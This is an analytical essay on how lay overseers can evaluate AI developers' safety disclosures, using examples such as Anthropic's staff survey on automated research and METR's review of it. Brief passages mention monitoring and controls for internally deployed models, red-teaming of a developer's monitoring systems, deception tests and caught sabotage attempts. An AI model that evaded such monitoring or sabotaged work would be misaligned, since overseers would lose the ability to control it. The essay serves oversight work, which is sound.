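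Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and a court could plausibly regard the safety of their models as mission critical. But the Caremark duty is a weak guarantee of good oversight. Mondaq (2021) notes that judges have called a Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. The duty requires directors to make an honest attempt to set up a reporting system, but the system need not be good. Shareholders enforce the duty, usually after a disaster, and regulators and charitable funders have no equivalent duty. A board could receive a long safety report every quarter, understand little of it and still meet the legal standard.

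### Regulators who rely on the company's engineers

Regulators have legal powers that most boards' advisers lack, but many have too few people who understand AI. Aitken and colleagues (2022) at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, consulted UK regulators for *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*. They found gaps in skills and readiness, and proposed a shared hub so that each regulator would not have to build its own team. In 2023 the UK's equality regulator, whose work includes discrimination by algorithms, told the government that its budget had not risen since 2016. In May 2024 a parliamentary committee concluded that the £10 million the government had promised for regulators' AI skills was "clearly insufficient".

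This evidence is limited because regulators who want more money have a reason to emphasise their shortages, and neither interviews nor budgets measure how well their staff would judge a safety test. The evidence still suggests that a small regulator shouldn't plan on having a specialist available whenever a developer publishes a report.

Hiring more engineers would not end the dependence on the company either. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs tens of thousands of people, including many engineers, yet it has long authorised manufacturers' own staff to do some of the work of certifying aircraft. This makes sense because the people who designed a plane know it best and the regulator could hardly repeat every test. The risk is that the regulator learns about a problem only if the company's staff find it and report it accurately.

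Boeing's 787 Dreamliner illustrates the risk. In 2013 its lithium-ion batteries caught fire several times, and the FAA grounded the plane. As Zurn recounts, the following year the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates accidents, found that Boeing had made misleading and unfounded claims about the batteries in its safety assessments for the FAA. Boeing's certification engineers had not tested the battery system properly.

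This was a failure of match and sufficiency, unlike the missing committee at Boeing. The FAA had a safety assessment, but a lay reader could not have told from its format that the tests behind it were poor. Discovering that required investigators who understood batteries, did not work for Boeing and could obtain its test records. A regulator without engineers needs a way to call on such people before an accident as well as after one.

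### Does compulsory disclosure work?

Governments often require disclosure when they don't want to regulate something directly. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that mandated disclosure mostly fails. For it to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to supply it properly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it well. A failure at any step can make the disclosure useless. The paper also points out that a person who could cope with one long disclosure may get dozens, and so read none carefully. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and few people oppose it.

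Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and were more optimistic. They agreed that many policies produce incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant information. They thought disclosure works when people get the information as they are making a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide, and when companies then notice that people are choosing differently and have a reason to improve.

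People who are optimistic about non-expert oversight often cite restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100. Customers can read the grade from outside and choose to eat elsewhere. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

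The last of these findings has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-analysed the Los Angeles case with more data in 2019. They showed that a salmonella outbreak had hit southern California especially hard before the grades began. As the outbreak faded, illness fell more there than in the rest of the state, and the original study had attributed the difference to the grades. Ho and his colleagues found no good evidence that grading had made people healthier. Their re-analysis was about illness, so customers may still have responded to the grades as Jin and Leslie reported.

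*Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places, found that the grades contained little information, even though they were simple, prominent and well timed, as Fung and his colleagues recommend. In San Diego almost every restaurant got an A. In New York a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection. Overall risk ratings such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low" could have the same fault, because a director can understand them at once without learning how consistently the company assigns them.

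Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is about ordinary consumers. It applies less strongly to overseers because a trustee, unlike a consumer, has a duty to read a risk report and can demand answers from the people who wrote it. The financial-expert rule also shows that a disclosure requirement can directly change what companies do, since many appointed an expert rather than explain publicly why they had none. Still, a trustee may not have time to read 186 pages closely, and may skim them much as a consumer skims a contract.

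### How a novice can judge between experts

An overseer will eventually have to rely on experts, who may disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this situation in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice lacks the knowledge to check which expert is right, but Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that the novice can use instead.

| Evidence | What a layperson can do | Main weakness |
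|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See whether each answers the other's objections | A quick and confident speaker may be wrong |
| Agreement among other experts | Find out who else holds each view, and why | They may all be repeating one source |
| Assessments by other experts, including credentials | Check qualifications and reputation in the exact field | The novice must trust whoever gave the assessment |
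| Interests and biases | Ask who pays each expert and what each could lose | A biased expert may still be right |
| Track record | Compare past predictions with what happened | Many expert claims never become checkable |

Counting how many experts agree can badly mislead an overseer, though it is probably the most tempting method. If ten experts agree only because they all trust an eleventh, their agreement adds almost nothing to the eleventh's opinion. Similarly, a developer might report that three teams reviewed its conclusion, but if all three read the same summary and none saw the test results, the overseer has roughly one opinion. An overseer needs no technical knowledge to ask what each team examined.

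Goldman put more hope in track records. A layperson who cannot calculate the date of the next solar eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Some claims about AI can be checked the same way, such as a forecast that a model will stay below a certain score until June. But if an expert says that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities and nothing goes wrong for a year, the expert may have been right or merely lucky.

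The disagreement between Anthropic and METR over the February rating for automated research is a useful test of these methods. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low rating. METR had less at stake, though it does need developers' cooperation to see private material. A lay trustee could reasonably treat Anthropic's loss of confidence by August as weak evidence in METR's favor, since the models had also changed by then. The trustee could not tell from this how large the risk was, but would have good reason to ask Anthropic for a written reply to METR's objections, and then to ask METR whether the reply dealt with them.

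### What a usable disclosure needs

Overseers need a list of items at the front of the full report, short enough that they will read it. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, audit committees typically met two or three times a year, according to Agrawal and Chadha, and an AI developer's trustees have many subjects to cover besides safety tests. Ten items might be a sensible maximum, although only trials with real readers can settle the number. The full report should still be available, because experts will need the details that lay readers skip.

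Each item should inform a decision the overseer has the power to make. If a disclosure says "Two of the five planned tests were unfinished at release", a board can ask for a delay, a regulator can request the missing results and a funder can hold back a payment, whereas "We tested the model extensively" gives them nothing to act on. If nothing an item could report would change what any of them does, it probably belongs in the full report.

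The items also have to be comparable over time. Boeing's directors could have followed the number of enforcement cases from year to year if the company had kept counting them the same way. Every report should repeat the same measures in the same order, show the previous figures alongside, and explain any change in method. An identical format isn't enough if the underlying inspections are inconsistent, as they were for New York's hygiene scores.

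Overseers will still need independent help with questions of sufficiency. They should arrange it early, because a board that starts looking for an adviser only after a worrying report arrives may have to vote before it finds one. The adviser should report directly to the overseers, have access to the underlying test results and not depend on the developer's management for future work. Badolato and colleagues' findings suggest that knowledge alone may not be enough, so the lay members should agree in advance to put the adviser's questions to management in their own names and insist on answers.

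## Judging today's model cards and system cards

Expert advice is expensive, so an overseer needs to know how much they can check using a developer's documents before paying for it. Some researchers have looked for the evidence behind individual claims in these documents, while others have recorded which topics from a list the developer covers.

### How many claims have evidence behind them

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on language models. Mahule used a three-point scale aligned with policy from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated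 and about 42% were in between. Safety claims were rated worst, with slightly more unsubstantiated (28.1%) than well supported (26.3%).

Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the main figure. The range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the choice of documents. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and outside testers write the HELM reports, so neither set of documents is much evidence about the long system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. Those companies have bigger safety teams and may support their claims better, but they also make more ambitious claims, which are harder to support. The figure also doesn't measure how many claims are false, because an unsubstantiated claim can still be true.

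*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) studied documents closer to those a large developer's overseers would read. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and checked whether an outsider could verify each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% (about 13 claims) passed. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test procedure, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. The study was a proof of concept, and even a random sample of 61 claims would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

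A lay reader can notice ambiguous wording, but the other two obstacles also stop experts. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found Anthropic more forthcoming than OpenAI or Google about contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. But it concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's own testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It added that this is common in the industry. An overseer who hires an expert may therefore also have to get that expert access to the developer's systems.

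### What a transparency score measures

The best-known scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

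The final average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The AI company xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. Wan and colleagues had made the indicators stricter, kept only nine of them unchanged, and scored four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The researchers compiled the missing reports from public sources, and these companies scored about half as much on average as those that submitted their own. Some of the decline is real. OpenAI, for instance, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

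The results on risk are more useful to an overseer than the totals. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but none gave enough detail for anyone to repeat those tests.

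A company earns a point on the index for disclosing something, whether or not it is true. IBM reported a score of 0.87 for deception, on a test where higher is better. A trustee can learn from this that IBM ran a test and published a number, but not whether 0.87 is good enough, and they would need IBM's records to confirm that it is accurate. A company can sometimes earn a point by admitting that it lacks the information, provided it names the supplier who has it. This is a fair way to measure candour, but it does not make IBM's score of 95 on the index a safety rating.

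Another ranking shows how much a transparency score depends on the list of topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to rate the public documentation of 50 AI models, deciding by majority vote whether each topic was covered in detail, superficially or not at all. xAI was among the leaders, at about 80%. Its much weaker result in Wan and colleagues' ranking is probably partly due to timing. They scored Grok 3, for which xAI earned no points on risks, whereas Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documentation for the newer Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. Mamirov and colleagues also gave 45% of the total weight to safety tests and severe risks. If a developer quotes a transparency score to its board, the directors should first ask which topics were on the list.

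Even so, most developers had large gaps on safety. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200. Some of the 50 were vision models, for which a deception test may make little sense, so the figure somewhat overstates the problem.

Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the cards they examined, including 97 for information about how to use a model. This variety complicates the simplest check, which is whether a card covers a topic at all. A lay reader who searches for "limitations" and finds nothing may have missed two pages under another heading. Before concluding that something is missing, they should ask the developer for a page number.

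System cards have also become much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Claude 4 card, published between those two, had 122 pages. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), 10.5 of them covered general safety tests and 36 covered tests for the most severe risks.

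Longer cards give experts more to work with, but a part-time director may read less of them. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from four developers and warned that length "can create its own opacity". He considers it more important that a reader can follow the argument from a test result to a threshold, and from there to the safeguards and the decision to release. The scores above don't directly measure whether a reader can do this.

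### Ten claims and four questions

Testing a claim against the four questions (presence, agreement, match and sufficiency) shows where a lay reader gets stuck. The ten claims below come from release documents for seven models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The oldest dates from 2024 and the newest appeared no later than June 2026. Samadi describes seven of them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe the other three in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which closely compares how three developers reported their tests for chemical and biological risks.

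All ten claims appear in the documents, so they pass the presence check. The table sorts them by the question that matters most in deciding whether to rely on them.

| Claim | Main question | Working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's overall risk is medium | Agreement | OpenAI takes the highest rating in any category. Persuasion was medium and the others lower, so the claim agrees with the scorecard. |
| Gemini 3 Pro reached none of Google's critical capability levels | Agreement | The short model card gives only the conclusion. Find the separate safety report, which defines the levels and explains the assessment, and compare the two. |
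| o1's test results are a lower bound on its risk | Agreement | Look for places where OpenAI treats a low score as proof that o1 lacks an ability. Any such place contradicts the claim. |
| OpenAI tested a near-final o1, and the released version may perform differently | Match | Ask which version each test used and what changed afterwards. |
| Claude Opus 4 has stronger protections because Anthropic could not rule out a weapons risk | Match | The decision follows Anthropic's stated rule. Only its logs can show where the protections were running. |
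| Muse Spark's chemical and biological abilities were probably high-risk before safeguards | Match | Ask Meta for the scores and for the cut-off it used for "high". |
| Claude Opus 4 got a certain score on 33 private questions about biological weapons | Sufficiency | Anthropic gave no sample question, so even an outside expert cannot tell how hard they were. |
| o3 scored the same as o1 on a virology test | Sufficiency | The numbers are right, but a harder version of the test showed a difference. |
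| Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models on chemical and biological tests | Sufficiency | Ask how human experts did on the same tests. |
| Muse Spark's remaining risk is acceptable after safeguards | Sufficiency | An expert has to judge how well Meta tested the safeguards. A layperson can ask who decided what was acceptable. |

A lay reader could answer the three questions about agreement by patiently reading published documents. However, the GPT-4o scorecard would be just as consistent if OpenAI had rated persuasion incorrectly.

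The claim about o3 shows how a correct number can mislead. The test, made by the research group SecureBio, asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, and disclosed that it had used a format in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick every right answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues point out that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format.

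SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI had released the o3 report, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide progress. But a director who read the report would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. They could have asked whether the test was still hard enough to reveal an improvement, though they would have needed someone who knew the test to judge the answer.

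Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, but it still gives the reader a much better idea of what the model can do. Any overseer can ask how a specialist would have scored, and the answer is usually a number they can understand.

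Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it released the model with the stronger protections as a precaution. Samadi praises this as a clear account of a decision under uncertainty, and a layperson can confirm that the decision follows from the rule. But even a careful reader of the card would not have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors, which dates from May 2025, the month of the release.

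### What the documents usually leave out

An outsider sees only the tests a developer chose to report. Suppose a developer plans eight tests. Two break down, and a third gives an alarming result that staff blame on a software error. The system card describes the other five. Every claim in it may be accurate, so a researcher who checks them one by one won't discover the omissions. None of the studies above could count missing tests. To find them, an overseer needs a list of the planned tests, dated before testing began, with the outcome of each.

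Developers also rarely state which results would have led them to delay or restrict a release. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index publish risk thresholds, but a threshold such as "significant help to a novice" is hard to use unless the company also specifies which test scores would count as reaching it. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. All three failed the same seven criteria, including one for giving concrete conditions under which the developer's conclusion would be false. Although Samadi praised the reasoning in the Claude 4 card, Anthropic explained there only what it would do if it was unsure, and did not specify precisely which results would have made it confident.

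Readers often can't tell who could have stopped a release. One indicator in the transparency index covers whether a company has a body that reviews important issues before a model is released. Such a body might have a veto or only give advice, as Axon's ethics board did. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published an organisation chart of the teams that develop and release their main model. An overseer should ask who made the decision, on what date, and whether anyone objected. Under STREAM, developers should also report notable disagreements about the results and how much time staff had to interpret them before release. A person without a technical background can see the problem if a company finished its tests on Thursday and released the model on Friday.

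The largest omission may be models that only the company's staff use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that California requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and that the EU's code of practice asks how they use a model in their own development work. But neither specifies what a developer should disclose about such a model. They propose a list of questions in four groups:

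- **Capabilities:** how the internal model is related to public ones, how it scores on a few tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it takes up.
- **Usage:** which tasks it does, how long it works without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** which monitoring and controls are in place, and whether staff have tried to get the model past them.
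- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour.

The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if the public can also use it. This is sensible because the same model can do far more damage with access to the company's systems than in a customer's chat window.

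A director with no technical training could understand most of the answers about usage and governance. For example, they could judge whether "Models work for hours without supervision, and a human expert reviews a third of their changes" is alarming or reassuring. The answers on safety measures are less informative, because a long list of controls does not show that the controls work. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

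### Which omissions the developers' reasons cover

Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators in the transparency index, saying that it withheld proprietary information to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. For example, it argued that details of training data could help people poison that data, and that exact computing figures, combined with other facts, would let competitors work out its methods.

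A specific reason for withholding information is more useful to an overseer because someone can test it. IBM and Writer both publish the computing power they used, so a commercial company can share this information. Google could reply that its models are more valuable and it has more to lose. An expert could assess that argument, but an identical reply on 27 topics gives them little to assess.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as a set of questions that teaches readers about biological weapons. But Reed and colleagues argue that developers can usually show one example with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done. Under STREAM, a developer that leaves out sensitive details can still get credit if a third party attests to them. Companies can also apply the security argument too broadly. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed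 enough about their defences against theft to earn the point, although companies often worry that describing these defences would weaken them.

Time pressure is a weaker excuse. Testers sometimes have very little time before a release, and one company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy to write a report. A shortage of time can explain why a test is unfinished, but saying so on the card takes only one sentence. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also withhold evidence of risks because publishing it could expose them to lawsuits.

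| What is missing | Do the reasons cover it? | What the developer could still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from tests about weapons | Mostly, for security | One example with dangerous details removed |
| Training data and computing power | Partly, as trade secrets | Rounded figures, or exact ones in confidence |
| Failed or dropped tests | Only their sensitive content | The name, date and outcome of every planned test |
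| The decision rule | Rarely | The result that would have delayed the release |
| Who could have stopped the release | No | The person's role, the date and any objections |
| Models used only inside the company | Partly, for security and as trade secrets | A public summary, with the details in confidence |

Most of these reasons are about what competitors or attackers could do with published information. They apply much less to showing it to a board, whose directors already have a duty of confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that developers publish summaries of internal use and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. They concede that developers would still run the risk of a regulator finding the details worrying. Before accepting the details, a regulator should check whether public records laws would force it to release them. A funder would need a confidentiality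 clause in the grant agreement.

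## Writing a safety claim that a non-expert can check

A board that persuades a developer to share confidential results still needs them in a form its members can use, and checkable claims are probably the best form. A claim is checkable if it contains enough detail that a particular reader, following a stated procedure, could find it false. For example, a trustee can check the claim "Our monitoring caught 58 of 60 attempts at sabotage" by asking for the list of attempts and counting them. "Our model is safe for internal use" is not checkable, because nothing a trustee could look up would contradict it.

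### The eight parts of a checkable claim

The claim should come first, in one sentence that names the model and the risk. The developer should state it only once, so that it isn't stronger in one place than in another and a director doesn't have to guess which version the company stands behind. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low" in some places and "low" in another. In the summary, it described Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. In the main text, it used the weaker phrase "not at (or very close to)" that point, although the same paragraph also called the model "still far from full parity".

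The claim next gives the threshold and the date the developer set it, so that the overseer can check whether the developer changed it after seeing the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of its invented examples, science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks the ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it and leads to more tests.

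The claim should give the result as a count out of a total, because a percentage or a reassuring phrase can conceal a tiny sample or a poor success rate. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace) gives the example of a popular image model trained on pictures and captions gathered by LAION, a nonprofit. The model's card said users could filter out harmful content using safety tags, and warned that some might remain. It did not mention that when LAION checked its tagging method on 3,000 pairs of pictures and captions, the method correctly identified only four of twelve harmful pairs.

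The fourth part is who ran the test and what access they had. This shows whether the developer tested its own model, and whether the testers had a realistic chance of finding a problem. The entry should give the version of the model, the time the testers had, and whether the safeguards were on. If they were on, a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer, and someone who bypassed the safeguards might get much more out of it.

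The developer should then list what it left out, such as unfinished tests, missing answers and redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside four large developers, has a usefully short redaction statement. It states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A complete statement would also identify the kind of material missing and who removed it.

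The sixth part covers what has changed since last time, so that readers can spot drift and unfair comparisons. It should include changes in method as well as results, and give the reasons for them, as Anthropic did when it raised its misalignment rating in August 2026.

The developer should also say what finding would reverse its conclusion. If it cannot name one, the test probably had little influence on the decision. Another invented example in STREAM lists five possible findings, such as the model beating the average human expert on at least two tests. The developer promises to raise its risk rating if three of them occur, and gives the list to two government institutes before testing starts. A lay reader can easily count how many of the findings occurred, even without being able to judge whether they are the right five.

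The claim ends with a signature, the signer's role, the date and a note of which results they saw. This exposes claims that nobody will take responsibility for and approvals that were only reported secondhand, like the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo that Sam Altman attributed to OpenAI's lawyers. There is a precedent in US law, which has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts since 2002.

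### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February claim about automated research shows how much difference these parts can make. Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do enough research by itself to speed up AI development dangerously. Its automated tests were no longer enough to determine this. In the model's system card, published the same month, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the useful range on most of them. The model scored 0.613 on a set of tasks resembling the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic had been prepared to rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6.

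The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if the software and tools around it improved. The risk report summarised their answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Most readers would take this to mean that 16 people had said no, but according to the system card, only 11 had at first said that replacement was unlikely. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that didn't seem to fit, such as that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic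 on reflection.

That was not quite accurate either. METR, which reviewed the claim using confidential material, learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had still counted them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR also saw the list of possible answers, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

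With its counts restored, the result would read roughly like this:

> We asked 16 of our technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. We contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Four then said it was unlikely and one did not directly answer. "Unlikely" meant a chance of less than 50%, and it was the lowest answer we offered.

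This version is much longer and supports a weaker conclusion. Fifteen people eventually put the chance below 50%, but they would have ticked the same box if they all believed it was 40%. A 40% chance of reaching the threshold within three months is a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

The other parts of the claim also need work. Anthropic's policy page shows that the company introduced a separate threshold for entry-level research on 31 March 2025, well before the survey. But the company had not decided how many of the 16 would have to say yes for the model to count as having reached that threshold. It wrote only that it would "broadly expect" many to do so, across most or all areas of its work. It is unclear whether five would have been "many".

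After running the survey, Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. In the risk report, it judged its models against a capability to fully automate "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams, whereas the survey had asked about replacing one junior researcher. Anyone who saw the two thresholds side by side, with their dates, would have had reason to ask whether an answer about the earlier one settled the later one. Anthropic had to clarify the new threshold again on 2 April because readers could not tell whether it referred to doubling researchers' productivity or, as Anthropic intended, doubling the pace of AI progress.

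Anthropic was more open about how this survey differed from earlier ones, which had focused on the staff who used its models most. This one deliberately included others. Participants estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, lower than in previous surveys. Without the note about the sample, a director could have concluded that the new model was less useful than the old ones.

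Anthropic disclosed less about access. Some of the participants' experience was with earlier versions of the model, and METR recommended that future surveys describe what access people had and for how long. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer used the survey to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, so the signature on the claim should give that person's name and the date of the decision.

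### Which flaws a layperson could have seen

METR raised nine issues in its original review. It called four of them minor and five significant, meaning that those five introduced real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

| Issue | METR's rating | What a reader needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Anthropic's records |
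| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | Significant | The risk report, which gave the cut-off in the question as "over 50% probability" |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | The risk report, by comparing the threshold with the survey question |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research is an early sign of automation in other fields | Significant | The risk report to notice the gap, and experts in those fields to fill it |
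| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Expertise in this kind of survey |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | The risk report |
| Anthropic followed up only the five who gave worrying answers | Minor | The system card, plus records to see whether anyone felt pressure |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | The survey itself |
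| The survey specified "modest" improvements but the risk report did not | Minor | The survey itself |

A patient layperson could have found four of these issues in public documents, including two of the significant ones, and could have noticed the missing argument about other fields. This would have been harder in practice, because they would not yet have had METR's review to guide them. The five original dissenters were mentioned more than 180 pages into a different document from the one containing the claim. If Anthropic had published the rewritten version, anyone who read the paragraph could have seen the missing answer and the 50% cut-off.

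METR needed both its access and its experience to find the remaining issues. Without access to the survey, nobody could have known that its most important question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Even METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, it could not check directly. Because METR had run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, it also doubted that staff could estimate such effects accurately.

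METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the risk report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated research in an important field. Some of this evidence arrived only after the release, so although it suggests that Anthropic was right about the risk, Anthropic could not have relied on it in February.

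An overseer told only that METR found the evidence inadequate might think the model was dangerous, while one told only that METR agreed with the developer might think the report was sound. Overseers should record separately whether each claim is probably true and whether the developer's evidence shows that it is.

METR anticipated Anthropic's corrections in the second version of its review and dropped two of the nine issues. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) dates the revised report to 26 May 2026, three months after a reader could first have relied on the original sentence.

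### What existing templates offer

STREAM is the most thorough template for reporting a test. It has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues refined with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues think a report must fully satisfy every criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

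They also require all the information to be in one document, even if the developer has published some of it elsewhere. The Opus 4.6 survey is a good argument for this rule, because the first answers were in the system card and the misleading summary was in the risk report.

STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks so far, though its designers think it would be fairly easy to extend. Its criteria also cover how a test is reported, not how sound the test is, so a developer could meet every one while describing a badly flawed test. The main difficulty for a lay overseer is that many criteria, such as those on how testers drew out a model's best performance, only make sense to specialists. The five criteria on interpreting results are more accessible. One calls for a prediction of how the model's performance will improve over the next three to six months, which an overseer can keep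 and compare with what happens. But STREAM has no criterion for a signature or for what has changed since the previous report.

Plain-language cards have the opposite problem, because they can leave out specific figures. Brooks and colleagues propose a short card for policymakers with six headings: purpose, data, performance, limitations, effects on society, and foreign competitors. As an example, they rewrite part of Meta's card for its Llama 3.1 model. Meta said it had trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and refined it with over 25 million machine-generated examples. The rewrite omits both figures and says the model learned from "data downloaded from the internet" and from "computer-rendered examples".

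The new wording is easier to read but gives the reader less to check. The proposed card also has no heading for thresholds or for the decision to release, and Brooks and colleagues report no test of whether policymakers understood it better. The card would work well as background for a trustee who doesn't know what the model is for, but the trustee would still need the numbers.

A structured safety case is most useful for showing how the parts of an argument fit together. Samadi describes a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. It starts with how an attack would happen, then covers the simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, the test conditions, and how the results link to the conclusion. A reader can follow the links between these steps and ask about the weakest one.

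The argument for Opus 4.6 had at least two steps. Anthropic had to show that the model could not automate AI research, and that AI research would be among the first fields a model could automate. It offered a survey for the first step and only an assertion for the second. A safety case would have made the missing evidence for the second step obvious. But a full safety case is long, and McCaslin and colleagues consider it much more detailed than a model report needs to be. An overseer could ask for a one-page checkable claim for each main step and leave the rest to an adviser.

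### Hidden uncertainty and box-ticking

Short forms can hide uncertainty, as the system card for Opus 4.6 shows. Its overview said that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could replace a junior researcher, and the original split of 11, 3 and 2 appeared only later, in the details.

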